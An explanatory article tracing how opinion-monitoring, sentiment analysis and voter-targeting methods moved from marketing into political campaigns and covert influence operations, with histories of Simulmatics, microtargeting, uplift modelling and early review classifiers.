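# How commercial opinion-monitoring tools came to be used in political influence operations

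## What opinion monitoring, voter targeting and influence operations are

In opinion monitoring, a firm continuously tracks what people say online about a brand, a person or an issue, and sells its findings. Voter targeting uses data about citizens to decide which of them a political campaign should contact, and with what message. An influence operation is an organised attempt to change opinion or political outcomes that hides who is behind it or what they intend. The three serve different customers and have very different reputations, but they use many of the same tools. Over more than sixty years, methods that companies use to learn what customers think have spread into election campaigns and then into covert operations, sometimes with the same data and sometimes through the same firms.

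The central tool of modern opinion monitoring is software that analyses text to work out what the writer thinks of something, and how strongly. This is called opinion mining or sentiment analysis, which Bing Liu's textbook *Sentiment Analysis* treats as one field. Counting positive and negative words is not enough, because people can imply opinions without stating them. Liu gives the example "I bought the car yesterday and it broke today", which states only facts, though any reader can tell that the writer is unhappy with the car.

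### Six steps, for a soft drink and for a candidate

A drinks company and a candidate for governor can both use such software, because the work around it has the same shape in both cases:

1. Collect data on people and on what they say.
2. Measure opinion, by survey or by software.
3. Sort people into groups that should respond alike, which marketers call segmentation.
4. Choose a message for each group.
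5. Deliver the message.
6. Measure the response, and begin again with better data.

Suppose a company's lemon soda is losing sales. The company gathers product reviews, forum threads and social media posts, and adds the e-mails and call-centre notes it already holds. Opinion mining software extracts the opinions in them. From a post such as "love the new can, but it's way too sweet now", it extracts a favourable opinion about the can and an unfavourable one about the sweetness. From fifty thousand posts, the company learns that sugar bothers its customers more than price does. It then divides its customers into groups by age, income or place, or by personality, values and lifestyle, an approach that marketers call psychographics. One group might be parents who read labels, and another students who want something cold. The parents get a message about a half-sugar version and the students get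 one about the taste. The company tests several wordings on a small panel, buys advertisements aimed at each group, and compares sales in towns with and without the advertisements. When people post about the half-sugar version, the company collects those posts and repeats the process.

The candidate's campaign has a great advantage over the soda company because it has a list of names. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes how American campaigns use this list, called the voter file. Nickerson directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. The voter file is a database of registered voters based on public records. It contains addresses, dates of birth and phone numbers, and shows which past elections each person voted in, but not whom they voted for. Analysts add census figures, precinct results and some purchased consumer data.

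To measure opinion, the campaign phones a sample of these voters and asks whom they support. A statistical model relates their answers to the file's data on them, then predicts the preferences of everybody the campaign did not call. Each voter gets a support score from 0 to 100. Among people with a score of 70, about 70% would back the candidate. The score describes groups, so a voter with a score of 50 may well have strong views that the model cannot predict. A behaviour score similarly estimates the chance that a person will turn out or donate.

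A campaign needs an experiment to choose its message. Suppose it phones 5,000 randomly chosen voters about housing costs, leaves another 5,000 alone, and then polls both groups. If 46% of the people it phoned support the candidate and 44% of the others do, the call raised support by two points on average. Analysts then look for the kinds of voters the call swayed most, perhaps young renters, and give everyone in the file a responsiveness score, which predicts how that person would react to the same call. Volunteers phone the high scorers and skip voters who are predicted to react badly. This is microtargeting, the use of data about a person or a small group to determine which political message they see. Nickerson and Rogers warn that the patterns analysts find can be flukes. An analyst may find that people aged 37 to 43 lean Republican in one dataset and have no reason to expect the same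 in the next.

Nickerson and Rogers say many popular claims about campaigns inferring voters' views from their magazine subscriptions and car purchases are overblown. Data on consumer tastes were expensive, covered few people, and mostly did not improve a model that already included a person's past behavior. The most important thing campaigns bought was current phone numbers. In 2014, at least, campaigns had adopted marketing's methods far more than its data.

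### Where persuasion ends and an influence operation begins

In the examples so far, the audience knows who is speaking. The soda company's name is on the advertisement, and the volunteer on the phone says which candidate she is calling for. Recipients may not know why they in particular got the message, and many people object to that, but they can take the sender's interests into account. They can't do so in an influence operation, which deceives them about who is speaking.

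*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines influence operations as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them a little more narrowly, as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by actors who do not reveal their true identity or intentions. Under both definitions, the test is whether the speaker or the purpose is concealed at the fifth step, delivery. An accurate message from a hidden sponsor can therefore still qualify.

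In one soft drink industry campaign, the sponsor was only partly disclosed. In the summer of 2023, as the World Health Organization was raising questions about the sweetener aspartame, dietitians on TikTok and Instagram told their followers not to worry. American Beverage, a lobby group that represents Coca-Cola and PepsiCo among others, had paid a dozen health professionals for at least 35 such posts, according to *The food industry pays 'influencer' dietitians to shape your eating habits* (2023), a joint investigation by The Examination and The Washington Post. The group replied that the dietitians had been open about being paid. By its own count, 11 of the 35 posts named it when they first went up. Viewers of the rest could learn at most that someone had paid for the post, unless they looked up the campaign's website and scrolled down to the logo at the bottom. Staff of the Federal Trade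 Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later sent letters to the group and ten of the influencers, warning that future failures to disclose could cost up to $50,120 each.

A candidate who pays for undisclosed posts runs less risk than a brand does. The FTC's disclosure rule for paid posts exempts political messages, and no federal election rule requires disclosure instead, as New York Times reporters explain in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026). The reporters found at least 87 people who had registered with SideShift, a platform where creators make short videos for brands and campaigns, and had posted in support of Democratic candidates in California, Michigan or Texas. Most of the posts did not mention money. One woman made dozens of videos for a candidate for governor of California. Weeks later, from a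 different account, she complained about the cost of living "here in Michigan" and urged people to vote for a Senate candidate there. Her home was in Kansas City, Missouri, according to corporate records.

Whether this counts as an influence operation is a matter of degree. Josh Greene, a left-wing influencer with nearly 800,000 followers, says he takes money only from candidates he would support anyway, so he sometimes hides a payment but not his opinion. A creator in Missouri who talks as if she lives in Michigan hides more, and comes close to being a persona, a fake online identity that somebody presents as a real and independent person.

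In the most extreme cases, the whole institution is a front. In August 2026 OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The institute also published an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favourably. The operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign of Russian from their English. They also used it to write social media posts, draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and summarise those channels' activity in Russian. ChatGPT could help with both messaging and monitoring because it runs on a general-purpose AI model, one that performs many kinds of task and has no single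 intended use. Typical posts drew few views, though the Telegram channels generally had ten to twenty thousand followers each.

A campaign can also be both commercial and political. In 2025 a number of pro-Trump influencers abruptly turned against a plan to stop people from buying soda with food stamps. Nick Sortor, a conservative journalist, compared their posts and alleged that a marketing company, Influenceable, had paid for them. American Beverage denied paying anyone (Food Politics, 2025), so any sponsor remained unidentified.

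### Three forms of drift

Drift, or function creep, is the gradual extension of a tool, dataset or firm beyond its original or accepted purpose. Opinion monitoring is susceptible to drift because its tools are dual use, meaning they serve accepted and harmful purposes about equally well. The term "drift" covers three rather different events.

Aaru, an American start-up, sells the same product to companies and political campaigns. It replaces survey respondents with AI agents, programs that each stand for a person of a certain age, income and postcode. Roytburg's *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (2026) reports that Aaru worked with the sparkling water company Spindrift on a new tea drink and simulated the voters in New York's mayoral primary. MediaPost's *IPG 'Simulation Studio' Measures Impact Of Advertising Before It Happens* lists three Aaru product lines: Lumen for companies,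 Dynamo for politics, and Seraph for the public sector, with the promise to "craft messages that hit harder than any weapon". Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Republican strategists were polling Aaru's simulated voters, testing advertisements on them, and following public mood through EyesOver, a program that scans social media. It is less clear how accurate the simulations are. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh likes to cite an example of his own choosing, a survey in which 82% of people said they would keep their parents' wealth manager, when by his account only 20% to 30% do. Aaru's simulated respondents came out at roughly 40%, which is closer but still off by ten points or more.

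Data and methods can also be put to a new use without any product changing hands. The consumer phone numbers in voter files are a mild case. Aaru built its simulated New York voters partly from credit card histories and food-delivery orders, which were not created for election forecasting. In the most notorious case, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica built voter profiles from the Facebook data of people who had never agreed to it.

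In the third form, which leads most directly to influence operations, a monitoring firm starts to spread messages itself. The firm already collects, measures and sorts opinions and checks the response every day, so it knows which groups are wavering and over what, and it can quickly see whether a message has moved them. It lacks only the message and a way to deliver it, and a client who has paid to learn what people think may well want to change their minds. A firm that does this under false names is selling influence operations as a private service, known as influence for hire. Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese opinion-monitoring company, has done so.

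### Politics at the origin

Part of the history of opinion research runs from covert work and politics towards commerce, whereas calling all this drift implies that the tools begin in commerce, move into politics and end up in covert work without anyone quite deciding it.

In *The Evolution of Sentiment Analysis* (2016), Mäntylä, Graziotin and Kuutila analysed 6,996 papers on sentiment analysis and its forerunners from a large database of scientific literature. The earliest dates from 1940. Three more, from 1945 and 1947, deal with measuring opinion in Japan, Italy and Czechoslovakia after the war. They conclude that the first academic studies of public opinion appeared during and after the Second World War and had a "highly political" motivation. Computer-based sentiment analysis took off only in the mid-2000s, with studies of product reviews, and turned mainly to social media from about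 2014.

The psychologist Hadley Cantril's Office of Public Opinion Research, whose surveys Princeton University keeps, ran its first survey less than a year after Germany invaded Poland and its last between the German and Japanese surrenders. *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley 2023) also traces communication research, the academic study of how media inform and persuade, to the war. From 1939 the Rockefeller Foundation gathered a few dozen social scientists to plan morale and propaganda work that the Roosevelt administration could not yet openly start. One of them was the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who had found that mass media campaigns seldom change minds on their own and do better alongside face-to-face persuasion. Over fifteen years, Lazarsfeld offered this finding to promoters of educational radio, then to wartime propaganda agencies, then to campaigns for peace and tolerance,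 and finally, with the Cold War, to psychological warfare. Sponsors set the topics, but Pooley adds that the researchers also used the sponsors to fund their own work on method.

The case for commercial origins is also strong. *A Gold Mine and a Tool for Democracy* (Igo, 2006) shows that George Gallup and Elmo Roper, who made their names by correctly predicting the 1936 presidential election, came to polling from business. Roper began by asking shops which engagement rings were selling. Gallup spent fifteen years at the advertising agency Young and Rubicam and created his poll in the evenings, at weekends and over lunch. Roper told a business audience in 1940 that "the advertising men" deserved the credit for developing opinion sampling, and then spent part of the war in charge of public opinion research at the Office of Strategic Services, the US intelligence agency. Even Lazarsfeld had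 run a market research bureau in Vienna in the 1920s. The literature search also has a weakness here, because it could find only papers that matched its list of phrases. Igo dates the start of academic research on attitudes to just after the First World War, and American newspapers had been running partisan straw polls since 1824, before market research existed.

Some of the movement from commerce into politics was deliberate. In *Broadening the Concept of Marketing*, published in the profession's own journal, Kotler and Levy (1969) asked whether the principles used to sell toothpaste, soap and steel would also apply to organisations, persons and ideas. "Drift", meaning a change nobody noticed, is a poor description of marketers who took up that programme. It may still describe the experience of people who gave their opinions and purchase records for one purpose and had no say when someone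 found another, whether the original purpose was commercial or political.

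## Sorting voters by computer, 1959 to 2012

Edward Greenfield, a thirty-one-year-old adman and political consultant, opened the Simulmatics Corporation on Madison Avenue in New York on February 18, 1959. The name combined "simulation" and "automatic". Ten years before Kotler and Levy suggested marketing people and ideas the way companies market soap, Greenfield set up the firm to try something close to that on a presidential election. According to the historian Jill Lepore, in History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, the founders thought that with enough data about enough people, and good enough code, they could predict what anyone would do and influence it with targeted messages.

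Greenfield was a keen Democrat whose party had lost two presidential elections in a row to Dwight Eisenhower. On election night in 1952, CBS showed viewers a computer, the UNIVAC, which correctly forecast an Eisenhower landslide from early returns, though its operators were afraid to release the forecast and held it back. *Put Not Thy Trust in Nate Silver*, in The New Atlantis, recounts from Lepore's book on the firm that Greenfield concluded Republicans had used television better and Democrats should be the first to use computers.

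He hired social scientists from MIT, Yale, Columbia and other universities, many of whom had trained in psychological warfare, according to an extract from Lepore in Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, led the research. Bill McPhee, the mathematician, had written a study of voting with Paul Lazarsfeld, whose findings on persuasion had already circulated among several propaganda agencies. The firm therefore started with an advertising man's salesmanship and the wartime researchers' methods, and it looked for a political client before it had much commercial business.

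### How the simulation worked

Pool and the psychologist Robert Abelson explained the method in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961), and again at book length, with Samuel Popkin, in *Candidates, issues, and strategies* (1964). They relied on old polls and did almost no interviewing of their own. The political scientist Kenneth Janda, in his 1967 review *Computer applications in political science*, counted some fifty national surveys from 1952 to 1958. Together the polls covered more than 100,000 people, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine*. The respondents had answered years earlier, without knowing that anyone would put their answers into a campaign's computer.

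The team sorted the respondents by seven characteristics: region, size of town, income, race, religion, sex and party. Combining these gave 480 voter types. One type was low-income white Catholic women in large Eastern cities who considered themselves Democrats. The team then grouped the survey questions into 52 "issue clusters". Some concerned policy, such as foreign aid, and others concerned opinions such as which party was better for people like the respondent. This produced a table of 480 rows and 52 columns, or almost 25,000 cells. Each cell recorded how many people of one type had answered on one issue, and the shares in favour, against and undecided.

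With 100,000 people spread across so many cells, the average type had about 200 respondents, rare types had far fewer, and no single survey covered everything. Pooling six years of polls helped fill the table, but relied on the types keeping roughly the same positions relative to one another when national opinion shifted. *Election Simulation* (1965), an article in a European sociology journal, mentions tests that gave "some suggestion" that they did.

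The polls also had too few respondents in any one state to say much about it, and American presidents win by states. The team got around this by assuming that a voter type behaved the same way wherever it lived within its region. They estimated how many people of each type lived in each state and added them up:

Kennedy's share in a state = the sum, over all types, of (the type's share of the state's voters × the share of that type voting for Kennedy)

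Greenfield and Pool had pitched this to Democrats with the example of a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South. Their model, they wrote, might show the speech losing 2 to 3% in Southern states that the party would carry anyway and gaining half a percent in a Northern state that it badly needed. (The pitch promised 1,000 groups of voters. The finished model had fewer than half as many.)

Up to this point the computer had only calculated weighted averages. Simulation also required rules for how each type of voter would react to an event that had not happened yet, and the researchers wrote those rules themselves.

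### The question about Kennedy's religion

In 1960 John F. Kennedy was trying to become the first Catholic president. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Some Thoughts on the Election* describes the expectation at the time that he would win back Catholics who had defected to Eisenhower, while Nixon would offset the loss by winning Protestant Democrats who did not want a Catholic president. Kennedy's campaign had to decide whether to address his religion openly or keep quiet about it. Late that summer, Janda writes, Pool's team simulated an election in which Kennedy addressed it openly.

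The rules differed by religion and party. For Protestant Republicans, the model repeated the 1956 vote. For Protestant Democrats, it took the normal Democratic vote and removed people who had told pollsters they would not vote for a Catholic. It moved some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy. The following example works the same way, but uses invented numbers, only four groups, and 1,000 voters in each state.

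| Group | Democratic share, religion ignored | Democratic share, religion in play | Voters in State A | Voters in State B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Republicans | 10% | 10% | 350 | 400 |
| Protestant Democrats | 84% | 68% | 250 | 500 |
| Catholic Republicans | 10% | 40% | 100 | 30 |
| Catholic Democrats | 80% | 90% | 300 | 70 |

Kennedy goes from 49.5% to 51.5% and wins State A, where 40% of voters are Catholic, but falls from 51.9% to 45.5% and loses State B, where 10% are. An issue can lose a candidate votes nationally and still help him win the election if he gains votes in large, close states and loses them in states he was already going to lose or win easily.

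Simulmatics told Kennedy's campaign that "the net worst has been done". The firm argued that Protestants who would desert Kennedy over his religion had already left, and that a bitter anti-Catholic campaign would now win over Catholics and others who disliked open prejudice. The Saturday Evening Post quotes the firm's advice that "it makes no sense to brush the religious issue under the rug". In September, Kennedy gave a televised speech on his faith to Protestant ministers in Houston.

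By Janda's account, the simulation's results had a correlation of .82 with the actual vote for Kennedy, which is impressive for polls at least two years old. The simulation therefore accounted for around two-thirds of the differences between states (0.82 squared is about 0.67). But a correlation only measures whether a forecast gets the pattern of highs and lows right, so a forecast that overstated Kennedy's vote by five points in every state would have had the same correlation. According to the notes to *Election Simulation*, the comparison in the team's book covered 32 Northern states, which leaves out the region where churchgoing Protestants were most concentrated. The same article points out that 1956 was the year of Eisenhower's landslide, so the rule that reused the 1956 vote of Protestant Republicans favoured Nixon.

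An ordinary poll already showed the trade between Catholic and Protestant votes. Gallup figures in TIME's *Thin Slices*, published before the election, compared Eisenhower's support in 1956 with Nixon's. Support had dropped from 49% to 27% among Catholics but only from 63% to 61% among Protestants, although Nixon was losing ground with nearly everybody else, including 13 points among independents. He ended up with 22% of Catholics, according to the Gallup figure in the National Catholic Reporter (1972). The simulation's contribution was to turn these shifts into estimates for individual states such as Ohio and Illinois, which a national poll could not do.

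### Did it help Kennedy?

Simulmatics said it had influenced two of the Kennedy campaign's decisions, to speak openly about his religion and to take a strong position on civil rights. The campaign publicly denied using the firm. Both sides had a motive for their account. Simulmatics was a small company that needed customers, and Kennedy, who had won one of the closest elections in American history, did not want people to credit a computer for his victory.

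Lepore found that the firm did supply reports to the campaign, but doubts that they did more than confirm what Kennedy's closest advisers already thought. Stephen Schlesinger, whose father was one of Kennedy's aides, went further, writing in a letter quoted by Digital Trends that the campaign was "savvy enough" to court Black voters and confront the religious issue without the firm's help. The Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* also calls the effect on the election overstated. No one can settle the matter properly because the 1960 election has no comparison group, but advice that matches what the client already intends to do is unlikely to have changed much.

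Some Democrats had objected before anyone knew whether the machine worked. Newton Minow, an adviser, wrote in a memo that in his opinion it "(a) cannot work, (b) is immoral, (c) should be declared illegal". After the election, a Harper's magazine article called the People Machine the "a-bomb of the social sciences" and suggested that it had helped Kennedy a good deal. The article caused an outcry, and alarm about Simulmatics later inspired Eugene Burdick's novel *The 480*. The New Atlantis reports that the article's writer, Thomas Morgan, worked for Simulmatics as a public relations man and did not mention this in his biographical note, and that the scandal raised the company's profile.

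The simulation itself fits the definition of open persuasion rather than of an influence operation, because Kennedy gave his speeches under his own name. The firm's publicity, however, hid its source.

### Shampoo, Saigon and bankruptcy

Simulmatics found commercial work hard to get. The firm's clients included Young & Rubicam, the agency where Gallup had worked, according to Lepore's *IF THEN*. It also devised strategies for "selling shampoo and dog food", according to Business Standard's *Before Google and Facebook*. But the big agencies had their own large data sets, Publishers Weekly's *If Then* notes, and Simulmatics struggled to compete. The New York Times hired the firm to help analyse the 1962 midterm elections, but the arrangement ended in acrimony.

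Pool had connections in government, and the Defense Department became the main customer. *The People Machine* (Spicer, 2020) describes projects for the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency in Latin America and Vietnam. In some, researchers monitored local and national media for keywords that might point to coming revolution or unrest. This was effectively opinion monitoring for a military client, some forty years before brands began paying firms to track what people post about them.

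The technique was content analysis, and by then computers could do some of it. Janda describes the General Inquirer, a program that the social psychologist Philip Stone and colleagues developed to look up each word of a text in a dictionary and add up scores. The political scientist Ole Holsti made a version with 4,000 political terms, which he rated by feeling, strength and activity, so "abandon" might count as negative, weak and passive. He ran it on messages between leaders in the 1914 crisis and the Cuban missile crisis. Later opinion mining software started from much the same idea.

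By the mid-1960s Simulmatics had an office in Saigon. Pool called Vietnam "the greatest social-science laboratory we have ever had". One analyst remembered the models from that war as precise to the second decimal place, but added that "we had no idea whether it was true". The firm also worked on a "Riot Prediction Machine" for American cities. The firm named a date and time for a riot in Rochester, New York, then said that the riot had taken place as predicted but that police had been on hand to keep it small, an explanation that made the prediction hard to disprove.

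MIT students protested against Pool and Simulmatics. Spicer writes that the company had in many ways served as a shell that hid academics' part in military research from the public. It was bankrupt by August 1970.

*Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating people with language models, blames the firm's breadth. The firm offered to model everything from the purchase of a dishwasher to the defeat of an insurgency, and it could seldom test its predictions, though in 1960 it could at least compare them with the November election result. The paper treats this lack of testing as a precedent for current simulations, but the comparison seems right to me only where clients accept answers that nobody checks.

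### From neighbourhoods to names

*SimPolitics* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a 1972 campaign manual, *Computers and Political Campaigning*, that gave Simulmatics only a footnote, though histories of computers in campaigns tend to lead with the firm. Most of the manual dealt with databases and direct mail, which campaigns could use to reach individual voters. A candidate might learn from the People Machine, Simulmatics' simulation, that low-income Catholic women in Eastern cities were wavering, but it could not supply their addresses because the people in the old polls were anonymous.

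Marketers solved part of this problem in the 1970s. Jonathan Robbin's company Claritas used a computer to group all American zip codes by how closely they matched on census figures such as income, education, housing and family type. The system, PRIZM, had 40 clusters with names such as "Blue Blood Estates" and "Shotguns and Pickups". Claritas then matched the clusters to surveys of what people bought and read. The system worked because people tend to live near others like themselves. A company that knew its customers were concentrated in Blue Blood Estates could send mail to every such neighbourhood in the country.

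Campaigns could use the same list. In 1978 the Democratic consultant Matt Reese worked with Claritas for labour unions in Missouri, which were fighting a ballot measure to ban compulsory union fees. Pollsters identified the clusters open to the unions' case, and the campaign sent its mail and volunteers to those neighbourhoods. Voters rejected the measure by about three to two. The targeting may not have caused the result, since the unions also spent heavily and registered many new voters.

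The method is imprecise because people in the same neighbourhood can vote differently. If 60% of a zip code leans one way, four in ten leaflets go to the wrong people. Demographic traits can also be poor guides to how someone will vote. A polling memo on President Nixon's vote, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, concluded that demographic groups seemed to matter little, and that voters' views of the candidates' personalities and abilities mattered more.

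Psychographics was meant to measure attitudes and values directly. In 1978 the research institute SRI International introduced VALS (Values and Lifestyles), developed by Arnold Mitchell, which used a questionnaire about attitudes to sort people into nine types. "Belongers", the largest group, were conventional and attached to family and community, "Achievers" were prosperous and ambitious, and the "Societally Conscious" cared about causes. Advertisers bought VALS to help them decide on the tone of a campaign. In 1989 SRI replaced it with a version that relied more on psychological traits and less on social values.

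For a political campaign, VALS had the same drawback as the 480 types. A campaign could learn a voter's type only if she had filled in the questionnaire, and almost no voters had. It could write a television advertisement for Belongers, but it could not send them mail because it did not know who they were. Cambridge Analytica later used Facebook data to try to guess voters' personalities without asking them.

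American election offices have long given parties their lists of voters' names, but for decades the lists sat in thousands of local offices in different formats. The Republicans built the first combined file in the early 1990s, about 15 years before the Democrats, according to *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections* from Harvard's D3. A 2002 federal law required each state to keep a single computerised list. To add consumer data, a vendor has to match the "Robert Hayes" on the voter roll to the "Bob Hayes" with a magazine subscription at the same address. Software does this by comparing names, addresses and dates of birth, and it makes mistakes.

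Even with such files, campaigns were slow to treat voters as individuals. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* describes how they used to guess a person's support from how the precinct had voted, and turnout from how many of the last four general elections the person had voted in. Someone who had voted in two was a "2 of 4 voter". Because campaigns guessed support by precinct, a Republican in a Democratic precinct might never hear from her own party.

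### Microtargeting in 2004 and 2008

George W. Bush's re-election campaign hired Alexander Gage, a pollster whose firm, TargetPoint, had done similar analysis for companies. In each contested state, the team interviewed several thousand people from a voter file that had consumer data attached. It then divided them into segments by what they cared about as well as how they would vote, with labels such as "Flag and Family Republicans" and "Tax and Terrorism Moderates". The team used a model to identify which facts in the file predicted membership of each segment, and to assign everybody else on the file to one. The campaign used these segments to direct its mail, calls and visits.

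The microtargeting in Bush's 2004 campaign combined parts that earlier systems had kept separate: survey answers, as in Simulmatics, attitudes, as in VALS, and a list of names and addresses. Journalists gave a lot of attention to the consumer data, reporting that bourbon drinkers leaned Republican and cognac drinkers Democratic. Bush won, and Republican strategists gave microtargeting a good share of the credit, but as in 1960, there was no untreated group to compare against.

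O'Reilly's *Essentials of Modeling and Microtargeting* explains that modelling and microtargeting are separate activities. A campaign can pick out every registered Democrat over 65 without a model, and an analyst can model precinct totals without targeting anyone. After 2004, campaigns increasingly did both at once. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign had the Democrats' new national voter file and gave individual voters scores for their likely support and turnout. Volunteers reported what people told them at the door, and analysts used the answers to correct the scores.

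### Uplift, or who is worth a phone call

Support and turnout scores still leave out the thing a campaign most wants to know, which is whether contacting somebody will make any difference. Direct marketers had run into this by the late 1990s. A shop that sends coupons to its likeliest buyers gives discounts to people who would have paid full price. They began to model the change that a mailing caused, and the method acquired the name uplift modelling. For turnout, the definition is:

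uplift = the chance that a person votes if contacted − the chance that she votes if not contacted

Two invented voters illustrate uplift, the increase in a person's chance of voting that a call produces. Ruth is 71 and has voted in every election for decades. Her chance of voting is 95% without a call and 96% with one, an uplift of one point. Daniel is 26, rents, and has voted once. His chance is 43% without a call and 52% with one, an uplift of nine points. A turnout score would put Ruth at the top of the list, but a thousand calls to people like her produce 10 extra voters, while a thousand calls to people like Daniel produce 90. At $3 a call, each extra voter costs $300 among people like Ruth and about $33 among people like Daniel.

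But some of those extra voters will choose the other side. Suppose 90% of the Ruths and 60% of the Daniels support the candidate. The 10 extra Ruths split nine to one, a net gain of 8 votes, and the 90 extra Daniels split 54 to 36, a net gain of 18. Calling the Daniels is still better, but by much less than it first appeared, and if only half of them supported the candidate, calling them would gain nothing.

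Nobody can observe the same voter both with and without a call, so analysts need a randomised experiment to estimate uplift, the difference the call makes. The same is true of the responsiveness scores that campaigns use. Analysts can fit one model to the people who got calls and another to those who did not, run each voter through both, and subtract the second prediction from the first.

The subtraction is error-prone because the effect is small and the errors in both models carry over into the result. If about half the people in each group vote, and each group has 5,000 people, the margin of error on the difference is about two points either way. Among young renters alone, with perhaps 500 in each group, the margin grows to about six points, and Daniel's nine points look less certain. The largest effect among dozens of such subgroups may well be one of the flukes that Nickerson and Rogers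 warn about.

Obama's 2012 campaign applied this on a large scale, with an analytics staff of more than fifty. It ran experiments on persuasion as well as turnout and gave voters responsiveness scores. It matched lists of target voters to household cable viewing records and bought advertising in cheap time slots when many of them were watching. It also simulated the election tens of thousands of times a night to decide where to spend. These simulations resembled Pool's, but the 2012 team had that week's polling and could check its forecasts against early voting.

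The campaign also had a Facebook application. Supporters who installed it gave the campaign access to their lists of friends, which it matched to the voter file. It then suggested friends in contested states whom the supporter might encourage to register or vote. Only the supporter had agreed to this. Unlike a message from a persona, the encouragement came openly from a real friend, but the campaign used the friends' data for a purpose very different from the one for which they had given it to Facebook.

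### What campaigns knew about voters

In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), the political scientist Eitan Hersh tested the impression, left by press coverage, that these campaigns knew nearly everything about everybody. He examined the databases that campaigns used, mostly on the Democratic side, and surveyed thousands of campaign workers. He treats the facts in a database as shortcuts, because volunteers knocking on doors cannot know each voter and rely on what the database shows them. He compares public records with other shortcuts that campaigns might have used, and with using none.

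Differences in American states' voter registration records provided something like a natural experiment. Florida and North Carolina ask voters for both party and race when they register, Pennsylvania asks for party but not race, and Virginia asks for neither. If consumer data were as revealing as the vendors claimed, a campaign would understand voters about equally well in all four states, since people in each buy cars and subscribe to magazines.

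Hersh, however, found that where the state recorded party, campaigns could pick out their supporters and concentrated on them. Where it did not, they relied on cruder signs, such as the neighbourhood, and made more mistakes about who was on their side. Commercial data did little to fill the gap. This agrees with what Nickerson and Rogers reported from their own work with campaigns. Mail vendors similarly recall, in Campaigns & Elections' *Why political mail is more indispensable than ever*, that targeting used to depend largely on age, gender and precinct, with party and race available only in some states. The vendors say that commercial data and better models have since improved targeting, but they have a commercial interest in saying so.

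Hersh found that campaigns' most effective source of voter data was the government form that citizens had to fill in to vote. The politicians who pass the laws on what that form asks, and on who may have a copy, also run the campaigns that use it. Hersh's evidence ends around 2012, and consumer data may well have become more useful since.

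## Software that reads opinions and the firms that sold it, 2001 to 2018

The campaigns that Hersh studied had to ask voters what they thought, or guess from their registration forms. By around 2000, people were reviewing films, cars and banks on public websites without being asked, and a few years later they were writing about politicians on blogs. Soon there was more of this text than any company's staff could read.

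Pang and Lee (2008), in *Opinion mining and sentiment analysis*, date the start of wide interest in the problem to about 2001 and count hundreds of papers in the years after. They attribute this "land rush" partly to machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples. The examples needed the right answers attached, and review sites supplied them in bulk because reviewers often gave a star rating along with their text. Researchers also enjoyed the puzzle and could see that businesses and intelligence agencies would want the results.

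Academic studies of public opinion had begun with wartime politics, but the terms used for the new software came from the stock market and retail. "Sentiment" entered the field in 2001, in papers about the mood of investors. "Opinion mining" comes from a 2003 paper that proposed a tool that would process search results for a product, list its features, and report what people thought of each.

Companies had good reason to want software that could read opinions. In surveys that Pang and Lee cite, 81% of American internet users had researched a product online, and 30% had posted a comment or review. Between 73% and 87% of people who read reviews of restaurants, hotels and other services said the reviews had significantly influenced what they bought. One industry analyst complained that clipping services and field agents could not keep up with 75,000 new blogs a day.

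Pang and Lee give the example of a computer manufacturer that wants to know why its laptop isn't selling. The firm can't easily survey people who didn't buy the laptop, but it can collect what they wrote about it. Some will call the design tacky. Others will wrongly complain that updated drivers are unavailable, and the manufacturer needs to know about that mistake too. Pang and Lee also expected governments to be customers, and in 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security had already funded university research on software to track opinion in the foreign press.

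### How a program learns to tell praise from complaint

In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan compared how well human intuition and statistics could sort 700 favourable and 700 unfavourable film reviews from an internet newsgroup. The star ratings determined the correct answers, and random guessing would get half of them right.

The researchers first asked two computer science students to list words that would reveal a reviewer's opinion. One student chose five words of praise, including "dazzling" and "brilliant", and five of complaint, including "awful" and "hideous". A simple program counted the words from each list and went with the larger number. It classified 58% of the reviews correctly with this student's lists and 64% with the second student's longer ones. The main problem was that the words rarely appeared. With the first student's lists, 75% of reviews ended in a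 tie, usually because they contained no words from either list.

The researchers then looked at which words occurred more often in one kind of review than the other, and made a list of seven words or symbols for each. It scored 69%. It included "still" as a sign of praise, as in "Still, though, it was worth seeing", and the question mark as a sign of complaint, as in "What was the director thinking?" People would be unlikely to think of either on their own. The 69% is slightly inflated, because the researchers drew their counts partly from the reviews they used for the test.

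Machine learning takes this further by giving a weight to every common word, in this case 16,165 of them. The simplest of the three methods that they tried works roughly as follows. Suppose a program receives 1,000 favourable and 1,000 unfavourable reviews, and counts how many of each contain a given word. These counts are invented:

| Word | Favourable reviews containing it | Unfavourable reviews containing it | Ratio |
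|---|---|---|---|
| great | 300 | 150 | 2 |
| still | 240 | 160 | 1.5 |
| slow | 80 | 160 | 0.5 |

Now a new review arrives: "Slow in places, but still great." The program has seen equal numbers of both kinds of review, so the odds that this one is favourable start at 1 to 1. It multiplies them by the ratio for each word:

1 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a 60% chance, so the program labels the review favourable. Words such as "in" and "but" appear about equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so their ratios are close to 1 and hardly affect the result. A word that had never appeared in a favourable review would have a ratio of zero, which would make the odds zero regardless of the other words, so the program adds one to every count.

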